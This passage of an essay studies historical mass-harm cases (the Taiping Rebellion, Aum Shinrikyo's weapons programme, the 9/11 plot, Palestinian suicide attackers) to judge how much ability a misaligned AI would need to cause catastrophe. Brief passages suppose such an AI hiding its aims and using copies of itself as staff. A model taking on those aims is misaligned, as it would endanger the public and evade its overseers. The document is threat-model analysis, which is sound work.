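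In January 1848 the authorities arrested Feng, and Hong left the province to help him. While both were away, two local men took over the society. Yang Xiuqing, an orphan who made charcoal for a living, went into trances and spoke as God the Father. Xiao Chaogui, a poor farmer, spoke as Jesus. When Hong and Feng returned in 1849, they declared both voices genuine.

Yang and Xiao had little or no schooling, yet they claimed divine authority as Hong had, and their claims succeeded within months. This is some evidence that succeeding with such a claim took less learning than Hong had. The evidence is imperfect because the two men could rely on an existing doctrine and congregation, and because people without schooling can be very able, as Yang was when he became the movement's best organiser.

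### The road to Nanjing

By 1850 the society had between 10,000 and 30,000 members. Officials ordered it to disperse and sent troops, whom its members defeated. On 11 January 1851 Hong proclaimed the Taiping ("Great Peace") Heavenly Kingdom, with himself as Heavenly King. Government forces nearby outnumbered the rebels by about ten to one, and the rebels prepared for a month before breaking out.

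Yang commanded the army, which failed to take the city of Guilin. In June 1852 a local militia killed about a fifth of the army at a river crossing. Feng died that month and Xiao in September. But the rebels gathered recruits as they moved north, and Platt estimates that they numbered half a million when they came down the Yangtze in commandeered boats. They captured Nanjing, a former imperial capital, on 19 March 1853 and massacred its Manchu population.

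Half a million is more than sixteen times the highest estimate for 1850, so the great majority had joined on the march and can hardly have known Hong. Many probably cared little about his visions. Los Angeles Review of Books' *What Remains by Tobie Meyer-Fong*, a review of two histories of the war, reports Platt's view that most supporters simply wanted relief from negligent and corrupt officials. Hong's doctrine gave people who already had grievances a common enemy and a government to fight for, which the bandit gangs of Guangxi had never offered.

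### A founder who stopped running things

In Nanjing, Hong withdrew into his palace and ruled by proclamation, while Yang ran the army and the government. Yang could also overrule Hong by speaking as God. Jonathan Spence's *God's Chinese Son* (1996) describes how Yang did this in December 1853, when he sentenced Hong to a beating, then relented after Hong prostrated himself to receive it. Hong could not reject Yang's claim to speak as God without casting doubt on revelation, the source of his own power.

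On 2 September 1856 Wei Changhui, another of the Taiping kings, killed Yang and his family with Hong's approval. Wei's troops went on to slaughter Yang's followers, by common estimates around 20,000 people. Hong then had Wei killed. Shi Dakai, the most capable surviving commander, left the capital the next year and took a large army with him. After that, none of the five kings Hong had appointed under him in 1851 was still in Nanjing.

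The war went on for almost eight more years after that, so the movement probably did not depend on Hong's management. Two younger generals, Li Xiucheng and Chen Yucheng, rebuilt the army. In May 1860 the Taiping routed the troops besieging Nanjing, and Li then took two of China's richest cities, Suzhou that June and Hangzhou in December 1861. Hong Rengan, who reached Nanjing in April 1859 and became prime minister within three weeks, took over administration. He proposed railways, telegraphs and diplomatic relations with foreign powers, and he brought back civil service examinations, but few of his larger reforms took effect. The Los Angeles Review of Books observes that Hong Xiuquan has only a "bit part" in Platt's account of these last years.

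Hong's authority still mattered. No general tried to replace him, and rivals like Yang had sought power in his name or God's. To found the movement, he needed a doctrine that people would die for and a claim to speak for heaven, but other people handled the logistics, military command and tax collection needed to run it. The founder of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect of the 1990s, by contrast, directed his followers' crimes himself.

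Zeng Guofan, the scholar from Hunan province who did most to defeat the Taiping, had succeeded in the examination system where Hong had failed. He had passed the highest examination and served in the Hanlin Academy, which wrote the examinations, though he too had failed several times at the lowest level. His learning did not make him a good general at first. His militia, the Hunan Army, suffered a disastrous defeat early in 1855, and the chronology in *Autumn in the Heavenly Kingdom* records that he attempted suicide on 11 February. He did not defeat the Taiping until nine years later.

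He also had foreign help. By 1860 the two sides were in stalemate, and Platt argues that British arms and training broke it. Britain helped partly because the American Civil War had closed one of its largest markets, which made trade with China more important.

Zeng's brother laid siege to Nanjing in May 1862. Li Xiucheng later wrote, in a confession that Zeng edited, that he had urged Hong to abandon the city but that Hong had refused, trusting heaven to save it. Hong died after an illness on 1 June 1864, and Nanjing fell on 19 July. The last Taiping bands held out until 1871, according to French's *The bloodiest civil war ever*.

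Hong's rebellion led to tens of millions of deaths, even though his judgement was much worse than he would have needed to hold China. He let a rival speak for God, then set off a purge that destroyed his own leadership, and he refused to leave a doomed city. These mistakes helped lose him the war, but they did not prevent the deaths, and some of them probably added to the total.

### How many died

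Nobody counted the dead, so estimates vary widely. Macmillan gives 20 million, Los Angeles Review of Books gives 30 million, and Times Higher Education's *Autumn in the Heavenly Kingdom* (2012), another review of Platt's book, reports estimates of up to 80 million. The historian Ping-ti Ho traced the usual range of 20 to 30 million to guesses by Westerners in the treaty ports, the coastal cities open to foreign trade, and thought it too low. Much higher figures come from comparing the population before and after the war. Cao Shuji made this comparison using local records and arrived at 70 million, the figure economists cite in Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018).

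Subtracting one population total from another is a risky way to estimate deaths. In *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, Gaddy and Gargiulo used simulations and comparisons with better demographic methods to test a common version of this approach, which projects totals from before and after a crisis using assumed growth rates and takes the difference. Its estimates were often wrong by large and unpredictable margins, because it needs more precise inputs than are usually available for such crises.

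If China's population before the war was about 410 million, an error of 5 percent in that number changes the estimated death toll by about 20 million, as much as the entire low estimate. A fall in population also includes people who moved away and children who were never born. A national total would also count the victims of other revolts in the same years, including a Muslim rebellion in the south-west that began in 1855. Twenty million is a reasonable working figure, but the evidence cannot rule out a much higher or lower one.

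### Deaths that no one planned

People died from famine, disease and suicide as well as battle, and historians have no reliable breakdown by cause. History Answers, a popular history magazine, attributes much of the death toll to disease and famine. It reports that most armies lost 20 to 25 percent of their men to disease and some lost half, probably to cholera from dirty water. A major cholera epidemic struck Shanghai in the summer of 1862, when the city was full of refugees. Armies on both sides stripped the countryside of food, and farmers who fled planted nothing for the next year.

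Hong's enemies did a great deal of the killing. When the Hunan Army took Anqing in September 1861, after a siege so long that people in the city were selling human flesh, it slaughtered the 16,000 survivors. It also massacred the people of Nanjing in 1864. The widely repeated figure of 100,000 dead there in three days comes from Zeng, who had reason to exaggerate his victory. Zeng also wrote to the throne that one could travel all day in southern Anhui and see only yellow reeds and white bones. The historian Tobie Meyer-Fong notes that this was a stock poetic phrase for carnage, so it is poor evidence of how empty the land was.

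Hong still bears heavy responsibility. He preached war against demons and told his followers that the Manchus were demons, so the massacre of Nanjing's Manchus followed from his teaching. But he did not plan a famine or an epidemic, and mass death in the Yangtze valley did not help him build the kingdom he wanted there. By contrast, the murder of Europe's Jews was one of Hitler's aims, and his officials organised it.

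It is also unclear how many people would have died without Hong. The Nian rebels in northern China and the Red Turbans around Canton rose up in the same decade for their own reasons, so the weak dynasty would have faced serious revolts anyway. But of the three, only the Taiping held a major city for eleven years, plausibly in part because of Hong's doctrine. The harm we can fairly attribute to him is how much worse the war was than the disorder that would have happened in its place, and nobody can measure that.

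The size of a catastrophe is therefore a poor guide to the ability of the person who began it. To cause deaths deliberately, someone has to foresee obstacles and keep control of events. Someone who sets off a conflict in a society already close to breakdown needs to do neither, and how capable they must be depends mainly on how unstable the society is. This supports premise 2 and suggests that even an AI with limited aims could do far more damage than those aims required.

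Hong's case is weaker support for the idea that an AI of modest ability could cause such a disaster whenever it chose. Hong could not have known in 1843 that his preaching would lead to war, and the same sermons in a quieter province might have produced a small sect or nothing at all. He also needed a friend, Feng, who was willing to spend years among strangers on his behalf, which goes far beyond the devotion some users already show to chatbots.

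## Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had most of the advantages that are decisive according to premise 2. Its members obeyed their leader, Shoko Asahara, it had plenty of money, and it worked on weapons for five years. It also had trained scientists, and Asahara wanted to bring about the end of the world. Yet its crimes killed 29 people in all, according to The Japan Times' *Tokyo court orders Aum Shinrikyo cult successor Aleph to pay ¥1 billion* (2019). Thirteen died in its best-known attack, which released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Anyone who thinks followers and persistence are enough for mass harm has to explain why the group killed so few of the people it meant to kill.

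The fullest account of Aum's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began interviewing imprisoned members in 2008. The prison limited each interview to an hour and allowed no recording, and the man who had run the biological programme did not take part. Danzig and colleagues think most of their informants were honest, but many had been sentenced to death and were recalling events from fifteen or twenty years earlier.

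### Asahara's hold over his followers

Asahara was born Chizuo Matsumoto in 1955, to a poor family. He was blind in one eye and had little sight in the other. At his school for the blind he had a reputation for bullying classmates and extorting money from them. He hoped to study at the University of Tokyo but did not get in, though this, like Hong's examination failures, is weak evidence of his intelligence. He worked as an acupuncturist and sold herbal medicines until 1982, when he was fined for breaking the pharmacy law.

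In 1984 Asahara opened a yoga studio in Tokyo. The next year a popular occult magazine printed a photograph in which he seemed to hover above the floor in the lotus position, and the article attracted many recruits. Investigators for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined similar pictures for *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). They thought the pictures were crude forgeries and that he had probably been bouncing on something like a trampoline.

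Full-time members gave Asahara everything they owned and broke off contact with their families. Some recruits paid thousands of dollars to drink his blood. Aum falsely claimed that Kyoto University had tested the blood and found unusual DNA in it. In early 1989 a member who had watched the group cover up an accidental death wanted to leave, and Asahara had him strangled. That November six members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of recruits, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Asahara taught that an enlightened person could kill a sinner to save the sinner's soul from hell.

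One of the six, a young doctor named Tomomasa Nakagawa, became depressed after the murders. Asahara shut him for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Twenty years later, Nakagawa told his interviewers that the treatment had increased his trust in Asahara. Another of the killers was just as distraught, and Asahara responded by hugging him. A third member testified that Asahara always assigned a crime to several people, so that each felt the others watching. Asahara had an unusual ability to control people, which, like Hitler's oratory, is separate from the intelligence that tests measure.

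### The science graduates

Many of Aum's members came from universities where Asahara had lectured. Danzig and colleagues give short biographies of the six people at the centre of the weapons work. Besides Nakagawa, they were:

- Hideo Murai, a physics graduate who had worked in research at Kobe Steel
- Fumihiro Joyu, who had a master's degree in telecommunications and left Japan's space agency after a month to join Aum
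- Kiyohide Hayakawa, who had studied landscape planning and worked for a large construction firm
- Seiichi Endo, who had researched viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University
- Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry

Such people followed a man who claimed to levitate. *Terror in Japan*, an essay comparing Aum with the left-wing Japanese Red Army, argues that Aum offered idealistic young people a way out of the pressures and rationalism of their parents' prosperous world. Tsuchiya and Nakagawa also joined for a more personal reason, to understand strange mental experiences that had troubled each of them.

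No published IQ scores exist for the six, but people with their education would very probably score well above average. Aum is therefore unlikely to have lacked test intelligence.

### Doubts about its size and wealth

Aum had about 1,300 members in July 1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989, of whom 390 were full-time. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the number in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. The Senate subcommittee estimated 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide, with three times as many in Russia as in Japan. If nearly all the members lived in those two countries, 10,000 to 15,000 were in Japan, which roughly agrees with Bleek's figure. But the larger totals seem to come from Aum itself, which had good reason to exaggerate, and they do not show how committed the Russian members were.

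Asahara had said that preventing the end of the world would take 30,000 full-time members, and Aum was small by that standard. The religion scholar Ian Reader (in *Globally Aum*) considers Asahara's failure to attract the following he wanted a significant cause of the group's turn to violence.

The figures for its wealth are less certain. The Senate subcommittee reported that Aum's net worth rose from under 430 million yen in 1989 to more than 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion, in 1995. History of War's *Aum Shinrikyo Cult/Terrorist Organisation* puts it at $300 million to $1 billion. The bankruptcy court's administrator found far less to distribute. The Japan Times' *Last payments set for victims of Aum* (1998) reported that by October 1998 he had sold almost everything and was about to pay 960 million yen to some 2,100 claimants. The Japan Times' *Aum's bankruptcy proceedings to end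 13 years on* (2008) put the final total for victims at 1.5 billion yen, or 1.5 percent of the Senate figure.

This does not prove the Senate figure wrong, because Aum had spent heavily, it had other creditors, and members may have hidden money. But the group is very unlikely to have had a billion dollars it could readily spend. In February 1995 members abducted an estate agent to get money for Aum, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The abduction suggests that Aum was short of cash by then. Even so, it spent millions of dollars on its weapons programmes, and Danzig and colleagues conclude that a lack of money, information or materials seldom held it back.

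### The attacks

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament. He confidently predicted victory but received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes in his district, and the campaign cost the group about $7 million. Bleek thinks this defeat turned Aum from preparing to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. Asahara soon ordered work on biological weapons, and that spring the group attacked targets including parliament and the imperial palace.

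The attack made nobody ill, and nobody outside Aum noticed it. Asahara had invited members to a seminar planned around the attack, on a remote island where he said they would be safe from a coming disaster. About a thousand came, and many of them became full-time members.

According to Danzig and colleagues, the group used or tried to use biological agents against six targets and chemical agents against eleven before the subway attack. Every biological attack failed, as did many of the chemical ones.

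The first attack to cause many casualties was in Matsumoto on 27 June 1994. Three judges there were due to rule on a land dispute involving Aum, and Aum members released sarin near the building where the judges lived. According to the Senate subcommittee, all three judges fell ill, seven other people died and more than 500 were injured. Fox News' *Study*, a report on the CNAS research, puts the death toll at eight and says the wind had shifted towards a nearby apartment building. The judges survived, but the court postponed its ruling, as Aum had wanted.

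On 20 March 1995, five members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. Sources usually report thirteen deaths, though some early counts give twelve. Estimates of the injured vary much more. Many reports say more than 6,000 people were hurt, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* describes a similar number as people who sought medical attention, which is a broader group. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, counts just under 3,800 injured, nearly 1,000 of whom needed hospital care.

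The attack was also rushed. Asahara learned on 18 March that the police were likely to raid Aum's premises, and he ordered the attack to disrupt them. The police raided the premises anyway on 22 March.

### Why the police acted so late

The Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation in August 1989, after its members had harassed officials and threatened to sue. Recognition brought tax breaks and, in practice, much protection. Japanese officials and experts told the Senate subcommittee that the law and official reluctance made it difficult or even impossible to investigate a religious group for crimes. Hirata (2001), one of the lawyers who had campaigned against Aum, disagreed, arguing that the existing laws were good enough and that the authorities had used the group's religious status as a reason for doing nothing.

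The police's record supports Hirata. When the Sakamoto family disappeared, an Aum badge was lying in their home. The police did not try to question Asahara until sixteen days after the murders, when he had already left for Germany, and they never pursued the lead properly. In 1993 residents of a Tokyo neighbourhood complained of a foul smell from an Aum building. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the Matsumoto attack, the police suspected a former chemical salesman who lived nearby. Less than two weeks later they went to investigate a strange smell near Aum's main compound, but left when members refused to let them in. Danzig and colleagues add that Japan's police forces were fragmented and that terrorism was not much of a concern at the time.

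Aum was very afraid of the police. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 for fraud in a land purchase, the group took this as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Danzig and colleagues conclude that such scares greatly delayed the weapons work but never changed Asahara's aims. After the subway attack, police arrested nearly 400 members in under six months. Japan executed thirteen members, including Asahara, in 2018.

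### How the organisation failed

Danzig and colleagues trace many of the group's technical failures to its organisation. Asahara kept the weapons work secret by limiting it to a small inner circle, which meant choosing staff from the few people he trusted. Aum could not advertise for experts as a government or company can, so it had to use believers who were poorly suited to the work. It also built equipment that it could have bought, partly for fear of attracting attention, and much of that equipment broke down.

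Secrecy also made mistakes hard to diagnose. When a biological attack failed, Endo blamed the equipment and others blamed what he had produced. The group could not ask an outside expert who was right, and the people who had caused the failure were also judging it.

Rank depended on devotion more than skill. Endo was an expert on viruses, but Asahara put him in charge of work on bacteria, with which he had little practical experience. He owed his position largely to his religious standing and his success in raising money, and the position let him keep his programme going through repeated failures. Tsuchiya knew far more about chemistry than most of his superiors but had little power. They treated him as a quiet junior who supplied technical skills.

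Asahara had no scientific training, yet he decided what the scientists should attempt and how soon. His followers regarded his orders as the will of God, even when the orders made no sense to them. He demanded attacks at short notice, and his deputies set production targets far beyond what the group could manage, which led to accidents. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the deputies also exaggerated their progress to win his favour. As a result, he often made decisions based on false information. The group spent some of its effort on fantasies. Bleek describes a trip to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes, and the purchase of land in Australia to mine uranium.

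The group also lacked the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", which Endo did not have. Bleek reaches the same conclusion about the biological programme, though he worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, so his opinion is not entirely independent. He recounts that a member fell into a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly poison, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of illness. Animal tests had found no clear effect either, but the group still used the product in attacks.

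Tsuchiya's chemical work went better because he had the right training. Still, the group produced sarin only in the laboratory. It built a factory to make far more, but the 2012 edition of the study concludes that the factory never succeeded. The first edition had reported that the factory made a small amount.

### What persistence achieved

None of this made the group give up, and Danzig and colleagues call its persistence impressive. It dropped projects and came back to them, redesigned equipment that had failed, and turned to chemical weapons when its biological weapons did not work. A writer at Boing Boing (2012) concluded that a successful attacker has to be willing to keep trying after most people would have stopped, but doesn't have to be "a criminal mastermind".

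That is true of the chemical work but not of the biological work, which took years and killed nobody. The difference seems to be partly that the group could learn more easily from its chemical failures. Tsuchiya and his colleagues had a fairly good idea of what they had made, so they could learn something from a failed attempt. Endo's team never found out what it had or what was wrong with it, and Danzig and colleagues still can't say for certain. Persistence helps much less when failures are hard to interpret. The same difficulty may contribute to current AI systems' weakness on open-ended tasks.

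### Too little skill, or a near miss

Aum's record may show that followers, money and persistence are not enough to kill on a large scale without the right skills, or that the group came close and failed by chance.

The Senate subcommittee took the second view. Chemical weapons experts told its staff that tens of thousands of people could easily have died in the subway if Aum had not made mistakes in preparing the attack. Danzig and colleagues agree that the attack could have been much deadlier, but give no number. Aum had destroyed its purer sarin some months earlier for fear of discovery and prepared a new batch in a hurry. Nakagawa believed that the group would have achieved mass production with a few more years. Steven Bucci, then at the Heritage Foundation, wrote in Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011) that only luck and "strange internal dynamics" had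 prevented a far worse attack.

Those internal dynamics were not luck, however. Aum rushed because its earlier crimes had forced it to hide from the police, and another secretive group under an impatient leader would probably make similar mistakes. Chance did affect the timing, since a raid planned for a year later would have given the group longer to prepare. But Aum also had good luck, because a more competent investigation of the Sakamoto murders might have stopped it before the subway attack.

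The case that Aum nearly succeeded is also much weaker for its biological programme. Bleek argues that the programme had so many problems that fixing any one would have left several others in the way. The group was therefore close to a much larger massacre in 1995 but nowhere near the apocalypse Asahara wanted. Even 50,000 deaths in the subway would have been half a percent of Sotala's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

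On balance, skill was the main limit on what Aum could do. This counts against any version of premise 2 in which position, followers, persistence and luck are enough. Hitler could draw on the expertise of a whole state, and Hong set off a war that other people fought, but Asahara needed a handful of followers to do difficult technical work in secret. They had enough test intelligence, but they lacked practical experience and a leader who would listen to people who had it.

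A misaligned AI would know a great deal from written sources, but Aum had little trouble getting information, so that advantage might not help much with work that calls for practical experience. Like Aum, the AI would have to hide its aims, which would make consulting outside experts risky. But it might not have to choose its staff from a few loyal believers if copies of itself could do skilled work. Bleek blames Aum's biological failures as much on its bungling as on the difficulty of the task. If he is right, a better-organised group with the same money and scientists might have killed many more people.

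## The 11 September hijackers and the measured ability of suicide attackers

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men from the Islamist organisation al Qaeda hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, roughly a hundred times as many as Aum killed in all its crimes. The hijackers had no scientists and much less money than Aum. Time reported that the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, put the cost of the plot at $400,000 to $500,000, nearly all of it from al Qaeda.

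Nobody measured the hijackers' intelligence, but the 9/11 Commission described their schooling, training and mistakes in detail. Two economists studied Palestinian suicide attackers between 2000 and 2005 and compared rough measures of their ability with the number of people each attacker killed.

### How al Qaeda divided the work

Osama bin Laden, al Qaeda's leader, and his deputy Mohammed Atef chose the attackers. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had an engineering degree from an American university, organised the operation, and his nephew in Dubai sent money. Four of the hijackers were pilots, and the other fifteen were to storm the cockpits and control the passengers. Thirteen of those fifteen joined late. *The Attack Looms*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on the preparations, quotes Mohammed as saying that they did not learn the full plan until they were in the United States.

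The first two men to arrive, in January 2000, were Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, veteran fighters who spoke little or no English. Al Qaeda wanted them to become pilots. They made no progress with the language. When they asked to start on jets, one pilot thought they were joking. By the end of May they had given up. Mihdhar went home to Yemen without permission after the birth of his first child. Mohammed wanted to drop him from the plot, but bin Laden insisted on keeping him.

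By then al Qaeda had better candidates, four friends who had been students in Hamburg. They had hoped to fight in Chechnya, but a stranger two of them met on a train put them in touch with a man who sent them to Afghanistan instead. Bin Laden and Atef gave them the mission almost at once. The Commission attributes the choice to the four men's English, years in the West and technical knowledge.

Their academic records were mixed. Mohamed Atta, whom bin Laden made the leader, had degrees in architectural engineering from Cairo and city planning from Hamburg, and people at his university found him very intelligent. Marwan al-Shehhi had to repeat part of his course and barely passed. Ziad Jarrah switched from dentistry to aircraft engineering. Ramzi Binalshibh failed tests and skipped classes until one school expelled him. He never obtained a US visa, so he became the plot's coordinator while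 the other three learned to fly.

The fourth pilot, Hani Hanjour, was at an al Qaeda training camp when the leaders learned that he already had a commercial pilot's certificate. A Saudi flight school had rejected him. In early 2001 an instructor in Arizona found his work well below standard and advised him to stop. He finished the course anyway, and that September he flew a plane into the Pentagon.

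These men are a rare example of people on both sides of the minimum ability needed for a role. Hanjour's success shows that the role required less skill than his instructors expected of a pilot. Hazmi and Mihdhar fell below that minimum, apparently because of their poor English more than a lack of intelligence. Al Qaeda gave them different work, and both were on the plane Hanjour flew.

Most of the thirteen late recruits were unemployed and had finished no more than high school. At least seven had started university, but the Commission mentions only one who earned a degree. Mohammed claimed that bin Laden could assess a trainee in about ten minutes. He and another senior member said that the most important quality was willingness to die, and the other man ranked patience second. Both were prisoners when they said this, and the CIA had tortured Mohammed, so their statements may be unreliable,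 but they are consistent with the recruits al Qaeda chose.

The organisation also had spare people, which someone working alone does not. Mohammed said it had planned to use 25 or 26 hijackers. At least nine other candidates backed out, had trouble getting travel documents or lost their leaders' confidence. Only four of the eight men it considered as pilots flew the planes.

### The hijackers' mistakes and the authorities' missed chances

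Hazmi and Mihdhar lived in San Diego under their real names, and Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. They rented a room from a man who had friendly contacts in the police and the FBI. Hazmi told a colleague at a petrol station that he would become famous. Atta and Shehhi were rude to a flight instructor, sometimes fought him for the controls, and failed an exam at his school. Jarrah made five trips abroad during the preparations, several of them to see his girlfriend.

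The authorities made mistakes too. The Commission lists ten missed opportunities between January 2000 and August 2001. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Mihdhar had a US visa, and two months later that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put either man on a watchlist or tell the FBI. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, one of al Qaeda's four unused pilot candidates, while he was taking flying lessons. The FBI's acting director did not hear about the arrest until 11 September.

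The hijackers were lucky that nobody followed them, but al Qaeda had also made the plot less dependent on any one person's luck. The Commission thinks that watchlisting Hazmi and Mihdhar would probably not have prevented the attacks, because neither was a pilot and al Qaeda adapted when other members could not enter the country. It allows that patient surveillance of the two might have uncovered more of the plot.

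The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, in which Islamist terrorists killed six people with a truck bomb, had encouraged the authorities to think little of such groups. One of the bombers, Mohammed Salameh, kept going back to the rental company to reclaim his $400 deposit on the truck. His behaviour was a poor guide to what the group could do, but the 9/11 Commission observes that the public remembered "stupid Salameh" rather than Ramzi Yousef, the clever man behind the bombing. It adds that the successful prosecutions led many people to underestimate the threat.

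Al Qaeda's members could learn flying, the one difficult skill they needed, from ordinary teachers, so the group avoided the problem that crippled Aum's biological programme. Instructors and examiners told the trainees how good they were, which let the leaders identify and replace those who failed. Al Qaeda also had a refuge in Afghanistan, where it could assess recruits without fear of a police raid. The attack otherwise required only modest skill, so followers, money and patience were enough in 2001. But the hijackers had not devised the plan, and much of the ability behind it belonged to Mohammed and the other organisers.

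### Age, education and results among Palestinian attackers

*Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) made the most direct comparison of ability with harm. It used Israeli Security Agency reports on 151 suicide attacks between September 2000 and August 2005, which killed 515 people. The sample included 148 attackers after cases with missing details were removed.

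The researchers had no test scores for the attackers, so they used age and education instead. They assumed that older attackers had more general experience, and that educated ones were more able or had learned something useful. Attackers counted as educated if they had studied beyond high school, even if they had not finished. The average age was 21, and the youngest attacker was 12. Eighteen percent of the attackers were educated by this definition, compared with 8 percent of the Palestinian population.

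Forty-two of the 148 attackers, or 28 percent, failed. Some had devices that did not work, some panicked or changed their minds, and civilians or security forces stopped others. Those who failed were 18.8 years old on average, and the rest were 22.0. Seven percent of those who failed were educated, compared with 23 percent of the rest. When Benmelech and Berrebi considered age and education together, the chance of failure was 4 to 5 percentage points lower for each extra year of age and 15 to 16 points lower for educated attackers.

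However, the sample contained only about 27 educated attackers, of whom about three failed. Three more failures would have doubled their failure rate from 11 to 22 percent, which is still below the 32 percent among the less educated.

The organisations did not assign attackers to targets at random. Attackers were about 4 percentage points more likely to attack a large city for each additional year of age, while education had no clear association with city size. Educated attackers were 13 to 14 percentage points less likely to attack a military rather than a civilian target, and age had no clear association with the type of target.

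Benmelech and Berrebi's regression, which covers the 106 attackers who did not fail, implies that educated attackers in large cities killed about 1.2 more people than uneducated ones. They report this difference as 5.9, but 5.9 is how much the difference changes between smaller places and large cities. In smaller places, educated attackers killed an estimated 4.7 fewer people than uneducated ones, so the difference in large cities is 5.9 minus 4.7. The 4.7 estimate is itself doubtful, because attacks in smaller places killed only 1.4 people on average, counting failures, and no attack can kill fewer than zero.

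By the same calculation, each extra year of age was associated with about half an additional death in large cities (0.69 minus 0.16), though this estimate depends on a coefficient that falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Neither age nor education had a clear effect on the number of people injured, which Benmelech and Berrebi attribute to the different types of injury and the way officials record them.

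Even when they include the target, the type of attack and the organisation, the regressions explain only about a quarter of the variation in deaths. The deadliest attacker in the sample killed 29 people and had only finished high school, although three of the five deadliest had studied beyond that. There is fairly good evidence that older and better-educated attackers failed less often, but only weak evidence that they killed many more people once they reached a target.

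### Why the estimates may not measure ability

If planners give their most trusted recruits the best preparation and the most promising missions, those recruits will succeed more often even if their own ability contributes nothing. The regressions control for city size and whether the target was military, but not for how well others had planned the attack. The economist Gary Becker, whom Benmelech and Berrebi quote, suggested another explanation for the pattern, that educated people agree only to missions that are likely to work because they have more to lose. But the regressions could also understate how much ability helps, if planners send abler people on harder missions.

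In *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism*, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2012) extended the data to the end of 2006, for a total of 157 attackers. They found that higher unemployment in a district went with recruits who were older, more educated and more experienced, and who attacked more important targets. Their explanation is that able people volunteer more readily when they cannot find good jobs, and the organisations then pick the best. This supports the idea that planners match people to missions, but it does not isolate the effect of ability on deaths. It is also not an independent replication, since two of the three researchers worked on the earlier study and most of the attackers must appear in both datasets.

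Education is also a loose proxy for test intelligence. It depends on family income and on whether there is a university nearby, and a boy of 15 cannot have gone to university however bright he is. Age is an even looser proxy, since IQ scores already correct for it. Older attackers probably had more composure and experience. Attackers who panicked or changed their minds count as failures in the data, though neither has much to do with solving problems. The results are therefore better evidence about goal-achieving ability than about test intelligence, and they suggest that some goal-achieving ability helps even an attacker whose superiors do most of the planning.

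An earlier study by Berrebi is a clear example of selection on the outcome. He found that 55 percent of Palestinian suicide attackers whose education he could trace had gone to university, three times the later figure, but he left out attackers who had failed or had killed nobody. Benmelech and Berrebi think the omission probably inflated the number, though the earlier study also covered a different period, and the organisations may have become less selective as they carried out more attacks.

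### Why some organisations kill more people

The attacker's own qualities explain little of the death toll, so it makes sense to look at the organisation. In *The Nature of the Beast*, Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) compared terrorist organisations around the world and found that larger ones killed more people, as did those with more connections to other groups, those that controlled territory, and those with certain ideologies. An organisation's age, state sponsorship and the characteristics of its home country were not important predictors.

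This fits premise 2's emphasis on followers and allies, but cause and effect are hard to separate. A group's size and alliances may partly result from its deadliness, because a reputation for killing many people could attract recruits and partners.

Large groups also seem to kill more people mainly by attacking more often. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, studied attacks from 1968 to 2008 and found that groups tend to attack more often as they gain members and experience. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, cite the same work as evidence that the distribution of deaths per attack does not depend on a group's size or experience. If so, a small group's next attack is about as likely to be very deadly as a large group's.

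### A few attacks cause many of the deaths

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Clauset, Young and Gleditsch examined 9,101 attacks since 1968 that each killed at least one person. The average attack killed 4.35 people. The largest, on New York in 2001, killed 2,749, more than 600 times the average and about 7 percent of all the deaths in the data. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, because extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve.

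Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to attacks that killed at least 12 people. In their fit, the frequency of attacks with *x* deaths is proportional to *x* to the power −2.38, so the share of attacks with at least *x* deaths is proportional to *x* to the power −1.38. For any *x* of 12 or more, attacks with at least 2*x* deaths are therefore 38 percent as common as attacks with at least *x* deaths, and attacks with at least 10*x* deaths are about 4 percent as common.

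The table compares this with a thin-tailed distribution, in which every additional 12 deaths, rather than every doubling, leaves 38 percent as many attacks.

| Deaths | Attacks per 1,000, heavy tail | Attacks per 1,000, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At least 24 | 384 | 384 |
| At least 120 | 42 | 0.2 |
| At least 1,200 | 1.7 | Practically none |

The two columns are identical up to 24 deaths, so someone who had seen only small attacks could not tell the two worlds apart. An attack that killed 1,200 people would need a special explanation in the thin-tailed world but would be a rare but expected result in the heavy-tailed one.

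The data contained 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. For that many attacks, the fitted power law gives an expected 0.3 attacks as deadly as the one on New York, which means about a one-in-four chance of at least one. Clauset and Woodard calculated the chance more carefully, leaving the 2001 attack out of the data when fitting the curve and allowing for several sources of uncertainty. They estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one such attack between 1968 and 2007.

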